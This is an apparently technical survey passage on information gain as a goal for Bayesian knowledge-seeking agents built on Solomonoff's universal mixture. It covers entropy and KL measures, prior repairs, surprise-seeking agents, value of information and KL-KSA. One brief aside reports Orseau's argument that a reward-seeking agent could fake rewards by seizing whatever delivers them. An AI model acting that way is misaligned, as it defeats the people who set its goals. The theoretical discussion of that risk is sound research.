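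Leike uses the last expression to define what an information-seeking agent maximises. The expression connects learning with Solomonoff's error bound, because KL(ν, ξ) is the mixture's expected error if ν is the true environment. The agent's expected information gain therefore equals its expected error relative to a forecaster who knows the true environment.

Sun and colleagues point out that the expected gain is the mutual information between the environment and the percept. Because mutual information is symmetric, the percept reduces uncertainty about the environment by as many bits, on average, as knowing the environment would reduce uncertainty about the percept. Calculating the gain from beliefs therefore gives the same answer as calculating it from forecasts.

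The proof assumes that each environment's probabilities for the next percept add up to 1. For some environments in the universal mixture, they add up to less than 1. Leike assumes that this problem does not arise, while Leike and Hutter rescale the mixture's forecasts before defining the gain.

### Where the expressions differ

The expressions are equal on average but can differ for a particular percept. When LOOK returns 0, the entropy of the beliefs falls by 0.778 bits and the KL divergence is 0.478 bits. When it returns 1, the entropy falls by 0.582 bits and the KL divergence is 1.082 bits. The two measures therefore rank the percepts in opposite orders of informativeness. This matters because the literature uses both. Leike defines the gain from a percept as the fall in entropy, whereas Sun and colleagues use the KL divergence. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017), a survey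 with experiments, informally describes an agent that maximises information gain as one rewarded for reducing the entropy of its model.

That description can be badly wrong for a single percept. Suppose the agent is nearly sure of the always-0 environment, with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, and LOOK returns a 1. The weights become 0, 2/3 and 1/3. The agent has ruled out the environment it was nearly sure of, yet the entropy of its beliefs has risen from 0.161 bits to 0.918. The KL divergence is 5.73 bits. Either measure works for planning, but the KL divergence seems better for judging what an agent has learned after the fact, since it is never negative and gives the most credit for overturning a confident mistake.

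The gain also depends on how the prior divides the possibilities into environments. Suppose we replace the always-0 and always-1 environments with a single "constant" environment that has their combined weight of 3/4. In this environment, LOOK returns the same symbol every time, and that symbol is 0 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3. The mixture's predictions do not change for any sequence of actions, but the expected gain of the first LOOK drops from 0.704 bits to 0.016, because finding out which symbol the constant environment returns no longer counts as learning which environment the agent is in. Two agents can therefore make identical predictions and still disagree about which experiments are worth doing. The same is true of the universal prior, because its list includes merged environments of this kind alongside the separate ones, and the gain depends on their weights.

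### Gains over several steps

For a plan of several steps, the information gain is the KL divergence from the weights at the start to the weights at the end. One might hope to get this by adding up the gains at each step. Let w, w′ and w″ be an environment's weight at the start, after one percept and after two. The logarithm in the definition does split neatly:

log₂(w″/w) = log₂(w″/w′) + log₂(w′/w)

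The gain over both steps is the average of the left-hand side, taken with the final weights w″. On the right, the same average of log₂(w″/w′) is the gain at the second step. The gain at the first step is the average of the other term taken with the weights w′ instead of w″, so the gains that actually occur need not add up.

Before the second percept arrives, however, the agent's expectation of w″ is exactly w′. By Bayes' rule,

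Σ ξ(e) · w″(ν | e) = Σ w′(ν) · ν(e) = w′(ν), summed over percepts e

where the forecasts are those for the second step. Individual weights will go up or down, but an agent can't expect a weight to rise on average, or it should have raised the weight already. In expectation the mismatch disappears, and the expected gain over both steps equals the gain at the first step plus the expected gain at the second. Sun and colleagues prove this for sequences of any length.

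Two LOOKs in a row show both facts, with all gains in bits:

| Percepts | Probability | Gain at step 1 | Gain at step 2 | Sum of the two | Gain from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 9/16 | 0.478 | 0.041 | 0.519 | 0.608 |
| 0, 1 | 1/16 | 0.478 | 2.322 | 2.800 | 2.000 |
| 1, 0 | 1/16 | 1.082 | 1.585 | 2.667 | 2.000 |
| 1, 1 | 5/16 | 1.082 | 0.063 | 1.145 | 1.278 |
| Average | | 0.704 | 0.287 | 0.991 | 0.991 |

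The last two columns differ for every pair of percepts, but their averages are equal. For example, if LOOK returns 0 and then 1, only the random environment is left. The first percept lowers that environment's weight from 1/4 to 0.2, and the second raises it to 1. The information gains from the two steps add up to 2.8 bits, but the gain measured from the prior to the final beliefs is only 2 bits.

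The gain measured from the prior can shrink as data arrive. Suppose an agent knows that a coin lands on one side with probability 3/4, and thinks heads and tails are equally likely to be that side. One head moves the weights to 3/4 and 1/4, a gain of 0.189 bits. If a tail follows, the weights return to 1/2 each and the total gain is zero, even though each toss changed the agent's beliefs. In a longer example by Sun and colleagues, a learner estimated the probabilities of three outcomes from 1,000 samples. The sum of the one-step gains rose steadily, while the gain measured from the prior fluctuated and often fell, leaving a large gap between the two.

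Sun and colleagues warn against treating information gain as just another reward, because information gains can be added meaningfully only while the agent is planning ahead, whereas ordinary rewards can also be added afterwards. The researchers also note that the additivity comes from the form of the KL divergence, so another measure of learning might not be additive.

### Scoring a whole plan

Additivity in expectation is enough for expectimax. The expected gain of the best plan that starts with action a and has n steps to run is

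Qₙ(h, a) = G(h, a) + Σ ξ(e | ha) · max over b of Qₙ₋₁(hae, b), summed over percepts e

where G(h, a) is the expected gain of the one action a after history h, and Q₀ is zero. Sun and colleagues prove that an agent with a fixed lifespan that always takes the action with the highest value, counting the steps it has left, maximises the expected gain over its whole life. What it has already learned is a fixed amount by the time it chooses, so it can't do better by planning for the total than by planning for the remainder.

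The second term of the formula is essential because an action that yields no information itself can still be the best first action. Suppose a cover blocks the sensor that LOOK uses, so that LOOK returns 0 in every environment while the cover is on. A second action, LIFT, permanently removes the cover and also returns 0 in every environment. A third action, PEEK, can work with the cover on. One time in ten, it returns what LOOK would return without the cover, and otherwise it returns a blank.

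With the original weights, LIFT and LOOK both have an expected gain of zero at the first step. PEEK has an expected gain of 0.070 bits, a tenth of LOOK's usual gain. An agent that plans only one step ahead will keep choosing PEEK for as long as it can learn anything that way, without ever removing the cover. Over two steps, choosing PEEK twice has an expected gain of 0.137 bits, while LIFT followed by LOOK has an expected gain of 0.704 bits. The agent gets all of that larger gain at the second step, and only if it first chooses LIFT, which provides no information itself.

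Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, call a plan of this sort an expedition, meaning a policy for a fixed number of steps. Its value is its expected information gain from start to end. They also restate a result of Orseau and colleagues, that this value equals the weighted divergence of the mixture from each environment, now calculated over whole sequences of percepts. For the two LOOKs, the mixture's forecast for the pair of percepts has an entropy of 1.491 bits, and the environments' forecasts have an average entropy of 0.5 bits. The difference is 0.991 bits, which matches the table.

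### How much there is to learn

The expected gain of a plan is the expected fall in entropy. Entropy can't go below zero, so no plan can have an expected gain greater than the entropy of the starting weights, which is 1.5 bits in the example. Two LOOKs have an expected gain of about two thirds of that limit, and further LOOKs bring the total expected gain as close to 1.5 bits as one likes.

This limit applies to the agent's expectation, and the agent may gain more information in the true environment, μ. But that expectation is an average over environments in which μ has weight w(μ), and one-step gains are never negative. The expected sum of the one-step gains in μ is therefore at most the prior entropy divided by w(μ). For the always-1 environment, this bound is 1.5 / (1/4) = 6 bits. The bound is loose, but because it is finite, the expected one-step gains must approach zero. Cohen and colleagues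 base their main proof on this kind of argument.

Leike notes that the agent's estimate of how much it has left to learn can rise after a percept, and that there is no general limit on the increase. For example, the agent that is 98% sure of the always-0 environment expects only 0.127 bits from its next two LOOKs. If the first returns a 1, it then expects 0.317 bits from the second alone.

### Why the universal prior has infinite entropy

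With the weights 2^(−K), the entropy of the prior is infinite. Weights that sum to at most 1 have infinite entropy whenever they tail off slowly enough. *Some Properties of Rényi Entropy over Countably Infinite Alphabets* (2011) uses the example of a distribution over the whole numbers in which n has a probability of about 1/(n log² n). These probabilities have a finite sum. But the surprise of n is roughly log n, and multiplying by it cancels one of the logarithms, so the terms of the entropy shrink only like 1/(n log n). Their sum grows without limit, but extremely slowly, increasing by about the same amount each time the number of terms is squared.

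The universal prior tails off more slowly still. Tadaki (2008), in *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability*, proved that its entropy is infinite whatever the reference machine. He works with weights 2^(−K(s)) on finite strings s, and the main step is to show that the sum of K(s) · 2^(−K(s)) is infinite. Suppose that it were some finite number d. Then, apart from a few short strings that need separate treatment, the numbers K(s) · 2^(−K(s)) / d would form a prior of their own, with a total of at most 1, and a program could approximate them from below. The universal prior dominates every prior of this sort, so for some constant c,

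K(s) · 2^(−K(s)) / d ≤ c · 2^(−K(s))

Cancelling 2^(−K(s)) leaves K(s) ≤ c · d, which would mean that no string has a complexity above a fixed number of bits. But there are infinitely many strings, and only finitely many have a complexity below any given limit, so the sum can't be finite.

A related paper, *A statistical mechanical interpretation of algorithmic information theory* (2008), extends the result to any infinite set of strings that a program can list, so it carries over easily to environments. For each whole number n, there is an environment that ignores the agent's actions, returns the digits of n in a code that marks its own end, and then returns 0 forever. Its complexity is that of n, within a constant, so these environments alone have infinite entropy. The agent can learn n just by waiting. After reading the whole sequence, it may still be uncertain whether it is in this environment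 or another that behaves the same way, but that uncertainty is at most 1 bit.

Every policy, even one that repeats a single action forever, therefore has infinite expected gain over an endless future. An agent that compared policies by total gain would have no reason to prefer one to another.

This doesn't contradict Solomonoff's error bound, which limits the total expected error in any one environment μ to K(μ) bits. The amount of learning is finite in each environment, but its average over environments is infinite because the prior gives so much weight to complex ones.

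### Repairing the prior

Cohen and colleagues avoid the problem by making the weights fall off slightly faster. They choose a number ε above 0 and set

w(ν) = 2^(−(1+ε) · K(ν)) / N

where N is the constant that makes the weights add up to 1. To see why the entropy is now finite, write the important sum as

Σ K · 2^(−(1+ε)K) = Σ 2^(−K) · ( K · 2^(−εK) )

As K grows, the factor in brackets rises and then falls towards zero, never exceeding about 0.53/ε. The weights 2^(−K) add up to at most 1, so the whole sum is also at most about 0.53/ε. The entropy of the prior is this sum multiplied by (1+ε)/N, plus log₂ N, which is negative. The entropy is therefore finite for every ε above 0.

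Tadaki shows that raising a universal prior's weights to a power below 1 makes their sum infinite, so they can't be turned into probabilities. The original weights, which correspond to a power of exactly 1, have a finite sum but infinite entropy. Any power above 1 makes both the sum and the entropy finite.

The new weights worsen prediction only modestly. With ε = 0.1, the weight of an environment with a complexity of 100 bits falls by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, before division by N raises it slightly. The bound on the agent's total expected error in that environment rises from 100 bits to at most 110. Every environment keeps a positive weight, so the agent can still learn any of them.

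The change does more harm to interpretation. Nothing in the theory singles out a value of ε, and the entropy of the prior grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so "the total amount there is to learn" depends partly on the analyst's choice. The new weights also lose one attraction of the originals, which was that they followed from feeding coin flips to the reference machine. Cohen and colleagues give the practical reason that finite entropy makes the analysis easier, and that seems to be about all one can claim for the change.

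### Finite plans and discounting

If an agent plans over a finite number of steps, its expected information gain is finite even when the prior has infinite entropy, so the prior's weights don't need to be changed. The expected gain at each step is the entropy of the mixture's forecast minus a nonnegative term, and that entropy is at most the logarithm of the number of possible percepts. With two possible percepts, the expected gain is at most 1 bit for any action and 10 bits for any ten-step plan. Leike and Hutter therefore keep the weights 2^(−K) and give their information-seeking agent a finite lifetime.

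Discounting also keeps the total finite. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before and there are two possible percepts, the discounted total is at most 10 bits over an endless future. Sun and colleagues show why even a familiar problem needs something like this. If an agent starts with a uniform prior over a coin's bias, its expected gain from T tosses grows without limit, in proportion to log T, because it can always estimate the bias a little more precisely.

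They also construct a case in which discounting fails. Their agent faces an infinite row of slot machines, the nth of which has n possible outcomes, and the first pull of the nth machine has an expected gain of about log n. If the number of machines within reach grows fast enough, the available gains increase faster than any fixed discount reduces them. The example requires an unlimited number of possible percepts, so it can't arise under Leike and Hutter's assumption of a fixed, finite set.

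One of the three expressions, the fall in entropy, is undefined under the weights 2^(−K), even for a plan of a single step. After any finite history, infinitely many environments still fit the data, including one for every whole number n that reproduces the percepts so far and then returns n. The posterior therefore has infinite entropy, as the prior does, and subtracting one infinite entropy from the other gives no definite value. The expressions based on forecasts are unaffected, so an agent that uses the unrepaired prior has to calculate its expected gain from them.

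## Information gain, surprise and usefulness

Expected information gain is easy to confuse with how surprising the next percept is likely to be, or with how much the percept would help the agent with some goal. An agent can calculate all three from its forecasts and weights, though the third also requires the goal's payoffs. The action with the highest value often differs among the three.

### Agents that seek surprise

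The first knowledge-seeking agents based on Solomonoff induction really sought surprise. Orseau (2011), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, wanted an agent that needs no teacher to define its rewards and whose only goal is to explore its world completely. He placed it halfway between Solomonoff induction, which only predicts, and AIXI, which pursues rewards. The agent has two versions, which differ in how much a percept e is worth after history h and action a:

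Shannon agent: −log₂ ξ(e | ha)

Square agent: −ξ(e | ha)

The Shannon and Square agents both prefer percepts to which the mixture assigned low probability. According to *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, each agent is named after its expected utility. For the Shannon agent this is the entropy of the mixture's forecast, and for the Square agent it is minus the sum of the squared probabilities, which is also highest when the forecast is evenly spread. Aslanides (2016) notes in *AIXIJS* that the two agents differ most over rare percepts. The Shannon agent assigns a percept with probability 1/1,024 a utility of 10 bits, ten times that of a percept with probability 1/2, and its utility has no upper limit. The Square agent assigns the same two percepts utilities of about −0.001 and −0.5, and its utility never exceeds 0.

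In the example with the actions LOOK and FLIP, the Shannon and Square agents both wrongly choose FLIP, from which they learn nothing. The Shannon agent prefers FLIP because the mixture's forecast has an entropy of 1 bit for FLIP and 0.954 bits for LOOK. The Square agent prefers it because its average is −0.5 for FLIP and −0.531 for LOOK. Planning further ahead doesn't help the Shannon agent, because no action with two possible percepts can have an entropy above 1 bit. FLIP reaches this maximum at every step and never changes the weights, so the agent flips forever.

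Rearranging one of the earlier expressions for the expected gain G shows where the extra entropy comes from:

H(ξ) = G + Σ w(ν) · H(ν)

Aslanides describes the two parts of the mixture's entropy as uncertainty and noise. Uncertainty is the agent's ignorance of which environment it is in, and noise is the entropy that would remain if it knew. LOOK's 0.954 bits consist of 0.704 bits of uncertainty and 0.25 bits of noise, while FLIP's single bit is all noise.

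If every environment is deterministic, the noise term is zero, and seeking surprise is the same as seeking information. Orseau's proof that his agent explores optimally applies only to this case, as he acknowledged to Muehlhauser (2013), in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. In a noisy world, he said, the agent may become addicted to noise and stare at a detuned television forever. (Even among deterministic environments, Leike and Hutter show, it can go wrong if the forecasts add up to less than 1.)

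Aslanides tested this in a simulated maze with a source of noise. The Shannon and Square agents got stuck on the noise and did not explore, while an agent that maximised expected information gain explored the maze normally.

Information gain also differs from predictive accuracy. Suppose a third action, SMASH, breaks the sensor so that every later percept is 0. The agent's forecasts would then be perfect, so an agent that wanted only to predict well would have reason to choose SMASH. But SMASH has an expected gain of zero and reduces all later gains to zero. Orseau told Muehlhauser that a knowledge-seeking agent gives no value to such traps, and Orseau and colleagues show that their agent for stochastic environments avoids them.

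### When noise counts as information

The separation of uncertainty from noise depends on how the environments are listed. Merging two environments, as in the earlier example, can lower the expected gain without changing any forecast, and splitting them can raise it until no noise is left.

For a single step of the example, we can imagine that a hidden bit fixes the result of any coin toss in advance. FLIP returns the hidden bit, and so does LOOK in the random environment. Each of the three environments then splits into two deterministic ones, each with half the original environment's weight.

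| Environment | Hidden bit | Weight | LOOK returns | FLIP returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always-0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| always-0 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1 |
| always-1 | 0 | 1/8 | 1 | 0 |
| always-1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |
| random | 0 | 1/8 | 0 | 0 |
| random | 1 | 1/8 | 1 | 1 |

The predictions are the same as before. LOOK returns 0 with probability 1/4 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 5/8, and FLIP returns 0 with probability 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1/2. For a longer plan, each environment needs a fresh hidden bit for every step. The new list then gives the same predictions as the old one for every sequence of actions.

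The information gains, however, are different. Every environment on the new list is deterministic, so H(ν) is always zero and G equals H(ξ). LOOK now has an expected gain of 0.954 bits and FLIP has 1 bit. Gain equals surprise for each percept as well as on average. When a percept e arrives, the environments that would have produced a different percept drop out, and the weights of the rest are multiplied by 1/ξ(e). The KL divergence from the old weights to the new ones is therefore log₂(1/ξ(e)), which is the surprise. For example, if FLIP returns 0, three environments drop out and the weights of the other three double, a gain of 1 bit.

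An agent that maximises information gain over the new list is therefore the Shannon agent. The two lists always give the same forecasts, but the agent chooses LOOK with one and FLIP with the other.

At the other extreme, if the mixture ξ is the only hypothesis on the list, every action has an expected gain of zero. For fixed forecasts, an action's expected gain can therefore be anything from zero to the full entropy of its predicted outcome.

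Solomonoff's predictor can be defined in two ways. The first runs a universal machine on random coin flips, which are hidden bits that fully determine its output. The second, which Leike and Hutter's agents use, is a weighted list of environments that may be stochastic. Both define the same family of priors, so there is no mathematical reason to prefer one for prediction.

The usual reply is that stochastic environments are the sensible unit, and Orseau and colleagues adopted them for their second agent so that it would not treat noise as information. The example gives this some support. After FLIP returns 0, three environments remain on the deterministic list, one for each original environment, with weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The agent has learned the value of a bit that will never affect anything again, and its forecasts for every later step are unchanged, yet it could keep collecting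 one such bit per step forever.

Some hidden bits do affect later percepts. Suppose FLIP gets its results from a pseudorandom generator, a program that turns a short random string called a seed into a long sequence that looks random. If the seed has 20 bits, the first 20 or so results are as unpredictable as coin tosses, but they gradually reveal the seed, and the agent can then predict every later result. It makes sense to count the early surprises as learning here because the agent could use the hidden bits again.

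This suggests measuring the information that a percept carries about later percepts, which can be calculated from the mixture's forecasts alone, without a list of environments. The first LOOK carries 0.418 bits about the result of a second LOOK. As the number of later LOOKs grows, the total approaches 0.704 bits, because a long enough run of LOOKs identifies the original environment. FLIP carries no information about anything that follows. The original list therefore gave the right figures for this example, but only because its environments make different predictions in the long run and the remaining coin tosses are independent within each environment. A drawback of this measure is that one has to specify which later actions the agent will take.

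A universal prior over stochastic environments still includes many deterministic ones, some of which list the results of the first n tosses. Listing n random results adds about n + K(n) bits to an environment's complexity, which divides its prior weight by 2^(n+K(n)). The fair coin gives each result a probability of 1/2, so its weight falls by a factor of only 2ⁿ. After n tosses, the environment that listed the actual results therefore has roughly 2^(−K(n)) times the weight of the coin, and this ratio shrinks towards zero as n grows. The gain from FLIP would be small under such a prior, though not exactly zero.

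Even with stochastic environments, the designer has to decide which unknowns to include when measuring information gain. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which compares several goals of this sort for artificial agents, treats each setting of a model's parameters as an environment. It adds that one could also measure what the agent learns about the hyperprior, which is the level above the parameters and governs them.

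 Stochastic environments seem the best default for an agent that wants to learn whatever it could use again, whatever its purpose.

### The value of information for a goal

An agent with a particular goal doesn't need to learn everything. Decision theorists measure what an observation is worth to it by comparing the best choice it could make after the observation with the best choice it could make now. Let U(b | h) be the expected payoff of a later choice b, given history h. The value of information from action a is

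V = Σ ξ(e | ha) · max over b of U(b | hae) − max over b of U(b | h), summed over percepts e

V can't be negative, because the agent can ignore what it sees. Suppose the agent will make one more choice and earn a point if it gets a 1. As in the earlier planning example, a LOOK beforehand raises its expected score from 1/2 to 5/8. The 0.704 bits are therefore worth 1/8 of a point.

If FLIP instead returns a 1 nine times out of ten in every environment, LOOK still has an expected gain of 0.704 bits, but the value of the information drops to zero. Even after seeing a 1, the agent would expect only 5/6 of a point from a second LOOK, so it would choose FLIP whatever it had seen.

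The contrast can be much greater. Suppose an agent is deciding whether to start a machine that it thinks has a 1% chance of being faulty. Starting the machine earns 1 point if it is safe and loses 1,000 points if it is faulty. Before deciding, the agent can read either the machine's serial number or a gauge that shows whether the machine is faulty. The serial number is equally likely to be any of 1,024 numbers and is unrelated to safety, so reading it provides 10 bits of information but doesn't help with the decision. The gauge provides only 0.081 bits, because the agent is already fairly sure what it will show. But without the gauge, starting the machine has an expected score of −9.01 points, so the agent would leave it off and score 0. With the gauge, the agent can start the machine only when it is safe, for an expected score of 0.99 points.

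The size of an expected gain limits how much it can be worth. If payoffs depend only on the environment and the agent's choice, and lie between 0 and 1, then changing the weights can raise the best expected payoff by at most the total variation distance between the old and new weights, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of this distance is at most √(0.35 · G), where G is the expected gain in bits. An expected gain of 0.01 bits is therefore worth at most 0.06 points, and an expected gain of zero is worth nothing. A small gain could be worth much more in the machine example because the payoffs there cover a range of 1,001 points.

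The condition on payoffs is important. If the agent earns a point for correctly reporting how the last coin landed, seeing the result of FLIP is worth half a point, even though it reveals nothing about the environment.

Seeking information for its own sake has one advantage over pursuing rewards. Orseau argued to Muehlhauser that an agent can fake rewards by taking control of whatever delivers them, but it can't fake knowledge, because it already knows anything it might plant in the environment. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal with this property, but he wasn't certain. The argument depends on leaving noise out of the definition of knowledge, because a surprise-seeking agent could build a random number generator to surprise itself.

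### Empowerment and epistemic value

Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it will observe. It is the maximum mutual information between the agent's actions and a later percept, over all probability distributions on those actions. In the always-1 environment, LOOK returns 1 and FLIP returns a coin toss, so the agent's empowerment over one step is 0.32 bits. In the random environment, both actions return coin tosses, so its empowerment is zero. These values do not change as the agent learns, so an agent that knows it is in the always-1 environment still has an empowerment of 0.32 bits, even though its expected information gain from every action is zero.

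Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which agents choose actions they expect to lead to preferred observations. A plan's score is commonly how well its expected observations fit these preferences, plus its "epistemic value", the expected information gain about the hidden state of the world. Epistemic value is the same kind of quantity as G, but for hidden states instead of environments. It also has the same ambiguity. If the hidden state includes how a coin has already landed, looking at the coin has an epistemic value of 1 bit.

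Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, ask where such an information term might come from. They describe the agent's preferences by a distribution over observations and compare two goals. An agent with an "evidence objective" seeks observations that are likely under the preferred distribution, which amounts to ordinary reward maximisation. An agent with a "divergence objective" tries to make the whole distribution of its future observations match the preferred one. The KL divergence it minimises splits into two terms:

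divergence = average divergence of each hidden state's forecast from the preferred distribution − expected information gain

Reducing the divergence therefore rewards information gain, which the evidence objective doesn't do. However, the first term can reward noise. Suppose the agent prefers 0s and 1s equally and the three environments are the hidden states. For LOOK, the first term is 0.75 bits and the information gain is 0.704 bits, so the divergence is 0.046 bits. For FLIP, both terms are zero, so the agent chooses FLIP, as the Shannon agent does. With flat preferences, the divergence objective is to maximise the entropy of future observations. Adding epistemic value to the evidence objective would favour LOOK.

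### What other policies would have revealed

To judge whether one way of exploring is better than another for every purpose, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, ask whether the history one policy collects can substitute for the history the other would have collected. Neither a total in bits nor the value for one goal can establish such a general advantage.

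Policy π is at least as good as policy ρ if histories from π can be used to imitate histories from ρ. A "decoder", a procedure that may use random numbers, turns a history from π into an imitation of a history from ρ. Its only information about the agent's environment is the history from π. The decoder's error is the total variation distance between the distributions of imitated and real histories, in the environment where this distance is largest. For any given length of history from ρ, it must be possible to make the error as small as one likes by running π for long enough. Policy π strictly dominates ρ if π is at least as good as ρ but ρ is not at least as good as π.

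In the example, always choosing LOOK strictly dominates always choosing FLIP. An agent that has only used LOOK can imitate a history of FLIPs perfectly by tossing its own coins. The reverse is impossible because an agent that has only used FLIP has the same distribution of histories in every environment, so its imitation of a LOOK must be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the environments always-0 and always-1.

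A policy that dominates another under this criterion collects evidence that is at least as useful for any decision with payoffs between 0 and 1, apart from an error that shrinks as it collects more. This is because replacing a real observation with an imitation lowers the best expected payoff by at most the decoder's error.

Viteri and colleagues' main example is a machine with an alarm that either rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the machine's display off. Play never reveals the answer but keeps the display on, showing random colours and digits that the agent controls. The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. An agent that inspects knows how the display works, so it can imitate everything it missed. Inspection therefore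 strictly dominates play.

Several common goals lead to the wrong choice. The Shannon and Square agents choose play at every discount rate, because the colours remain unpredictable. So does an agent that maximises empowerment, since only an active display responds to its actions. An agent given a bonus for rarely seen observations also chooses play if it plans at least 64 steps ahead.

An agent that maximises expected information gain chooses inspection if it discounts the future or plans for a fixed number of steps. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first opportunity, 1/8 at the second, and so on. This distribution has 2 bits of entropy. Inspection provides 1 bit immediately, and listening provides the rest. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, inspection is worth 1.68 bits in total and play is worth 1.27.

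Without discounting, the agent has no preference among policies, because they all have a total expected gain of 2 bits. Even an agent that only listens can expect this much, because it will hear any alarm that rings, and a long silence makes it nearly certain that none will. After ten silent opportunities, the probability of a later alarm is 1 in 1,025. But however long the agent listens, there are environments in which the alarm is still to come, and the agent's history in these is identical to its history when the alarm never rings. A decoder that has to reproduce the inspection result is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of the two cases.

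This criterion also depends on what counts as an environment. If the environment included the display's future colours as hidden bits, an agent that inspected could no longer imitate them correctly. Neither mode would then dominate the other, and an agent maximising information gain would choose play. Viteri and colleagues leave open how to check the assumptions that connect what an agent has observed with what it has not observed.

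### Adding up changes in belief

Another of their examples tests whether a measure of learning favours many small steps over one large one. An agent has to discover four random bits. FULL reveals all four at once, while PARTIAL reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. Viteri and colleagues compare information gain with three other measures of how far the weights move at each step. The Brier measure adds up the squared changes in the weights, the absolute measure adds up their absolute changes, and the Hellinger measure adds up the squared changes in their square roots. Without discounting, the totals are:

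| Measure | FULL | PARTIAL |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain (bits) | 4 | 3 |
| Brier | 0.94 | 0.44 |
| Hellinger | 1.50 | 1.76 |
| Absolute | 1.88 | 3.00 |

The Hellinger and absolute measures rank PARTIAL above FULL, even though PARTIAL reveals strictly less. Information gain and the Brier measure rank FULL higher because their expected totals depend only on the agent's initial and final beliefs. This additivity also makes information gain suitable for planning.

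Viteri and colleagues prove that, for a finite list of environments that all have positive prior weight, a policy that strictly dominates another also has a strictly higher total undiscounted expected information gain. This holds even if no policy can identify the environment with certainty.

The proof first shows that if one policy dominates another but gains hardly any more information, the dominated policy's histories can reproduce the other's with a small average error. If this average is ε and the smallest prior weight is a, the error in each environment is at most ε/a, because a larger error would push the average above ε. For example, if the smallest weight is 1/1,000, an average error of 0.0001 means an error of at most 0.1 in every environment. Therefore, if one policy dominates another and both gain the same total information, each can reproduce the other's histories, so the dominance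 is not strict.

Viteri and colleagues also compared goals numerically, on 22 small problems with four or eight environments each. They computed the best three-step policy for each goal, then tested how well its histories could reproduce those of all 32,768 possible four-step plans, counting the worst error. Policies chosen to minimise the average reproduction error over three-step plans did better than policies chosen by the Brier measure on 18 problems, tied on two and did worse on two. The researchers then chose policies that minimised the largest three-step error, while requiring a Brier score at least as high as that of the average-error policies. These did better than the average-error policies on 15 problems and worse on 6.

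These results don't show that any of the goals is best. In 84 of 88 direct comparisons between a policy chosen for low reproduction error and a Brier policy, neither could reproduce the other's histories exactly, so each had learned something the other had missed. The researchers also designed the analysis after looking at the problems, and an earlier test with sixteen target plans produced no wins over the Brier measure.

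### Infinitely many environments

The universal prior covers infinitely many environments, so it has no smallest weight, and the proof for finite lists does not apply. The average error can be tiny while the error in some environment stays at 1/2, as happens with the alarm environments. These are all computable, so the universal prior includes them. An agent whose weights had narrowed to a family like the alarm environments could find two policies equally good by total information gain, even though one strictly dominated the other.

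With the weights 2^(−K), the totals don't help anyway, because every policy has an infinite total. The steeper weights of Cohen and colleagues make the totals finite, but that isn't enough to restore the guarantee, which fails for the alarm even though its prior also has finite entropy and gives every environment a positive weight.

Viteri and colleagues extend the guarantee to some infinite lists. The list must be "compact", which means that every sequence of environments on it has a subsequence whose predictions approach those of an environment on the list. The list in the alarm example is not compact. As the delay grows, its environments approach one that is not on the list, in which inspection indicates that an alarm will ring but it never does. The class of computable environments is not compact either, since a sequence of computable environments can approach one that no program can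 compute.

How much this matters depends on whether one cares about average or worst-case performance. A Bayesian agent that has listened ten times and heard nothing has good reason to stop worrying about the alarm. But the weights of a universal prior depend on the reference machine, and an environment with a tiny weight on one machine may have a large weight on another. This is a reason to want some assurance about performance in each environment separately.

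For any list of environments, Viteri and colleagues define a score that is always higher for a policy that strictly dominates another. It combines a policy's reproduction errors over an infinite series of plans. However, no algorithm can calculate such a score for every computable policy, even when there are only two environments. A policy might wait for some program to halt before making its one informative observation, so scoring it would require knowing whether the program ever halts.

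Discounting removes the tie in the alarm example, but it makes the agent impatient. If FULL revealed its four bits only after a delay of 20 steps, it would be worth 0.49 bits with a discount factor of 0.9, compared with 2.71 bits for PARTIAL. The agent would choose PARTIAL and never learn the fourth bit.

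## Agents that plan to learn

An agent can make information gain its only goal, or it can pursue reward and use information gain to decide when to explore. Theorists have built both kinds of agent on the universal mixture and proved that they eventually learn what they need to know. These proofs are asymptotic and do not bound the harm an agent may suffer while it is still learning.

### Seeking only information

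The Kullback–Leibler knowledge-seeking agent (KL-KSA), which Orseau and colleagues designed in 2013, ignores rewards and follows the plan with the highest expected information gain. It either looks a fixed number of steps ahead or discounts later gains.

Orseau and colleagues prove that KL-KSA's predictions become accurate for every plan it could begin from its current position, including plans it never carries out. Bayesian agents in general are not guaranteed to learn the consequences of actions they don't take, as the example of the agent that always plays FLIP showed.

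The reason is easiest to see with a finite-entropy prior. A plan's expected gain is a weighted average of the mixture's errors, Σ w(ν | h) · KL(ν, ξ), and no term in the sum is negative. One of the terms belongs to the true environment μ, so for every plan

KL(μ, ξ) ≤ expected gain of the plan / w(μ | h)

KL-KSA follows the plan with the highest expected information gain. The total information available is finite, so this gain falls towards zero, and so does the gain from every other plan. The true environment's weight stays above some positive number, so the mixture's error for every plan also shrinks to zero. For example, if the true environment has a weight of 0.1 and no plan has an expected gain above 0.001 bits, the mixture's error for any plan is at most 0.01 bits.

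This guarantee holds only if the true environment is on the list, and it covers only what the agent can still do. For example, the impatient agent that chose PARTIAL over FULL can eventually predict the results of every remaining plan perfectly without ever learning the fourth bit.

Whether an agent learns can also depend on how far ahead it plans. In the example with the covered sensor, an agent that plans one step ahead and has no PEEK action may never learn anything. It correctly predicts the result of each single action, but not the result of LIFT followed by LOOK.

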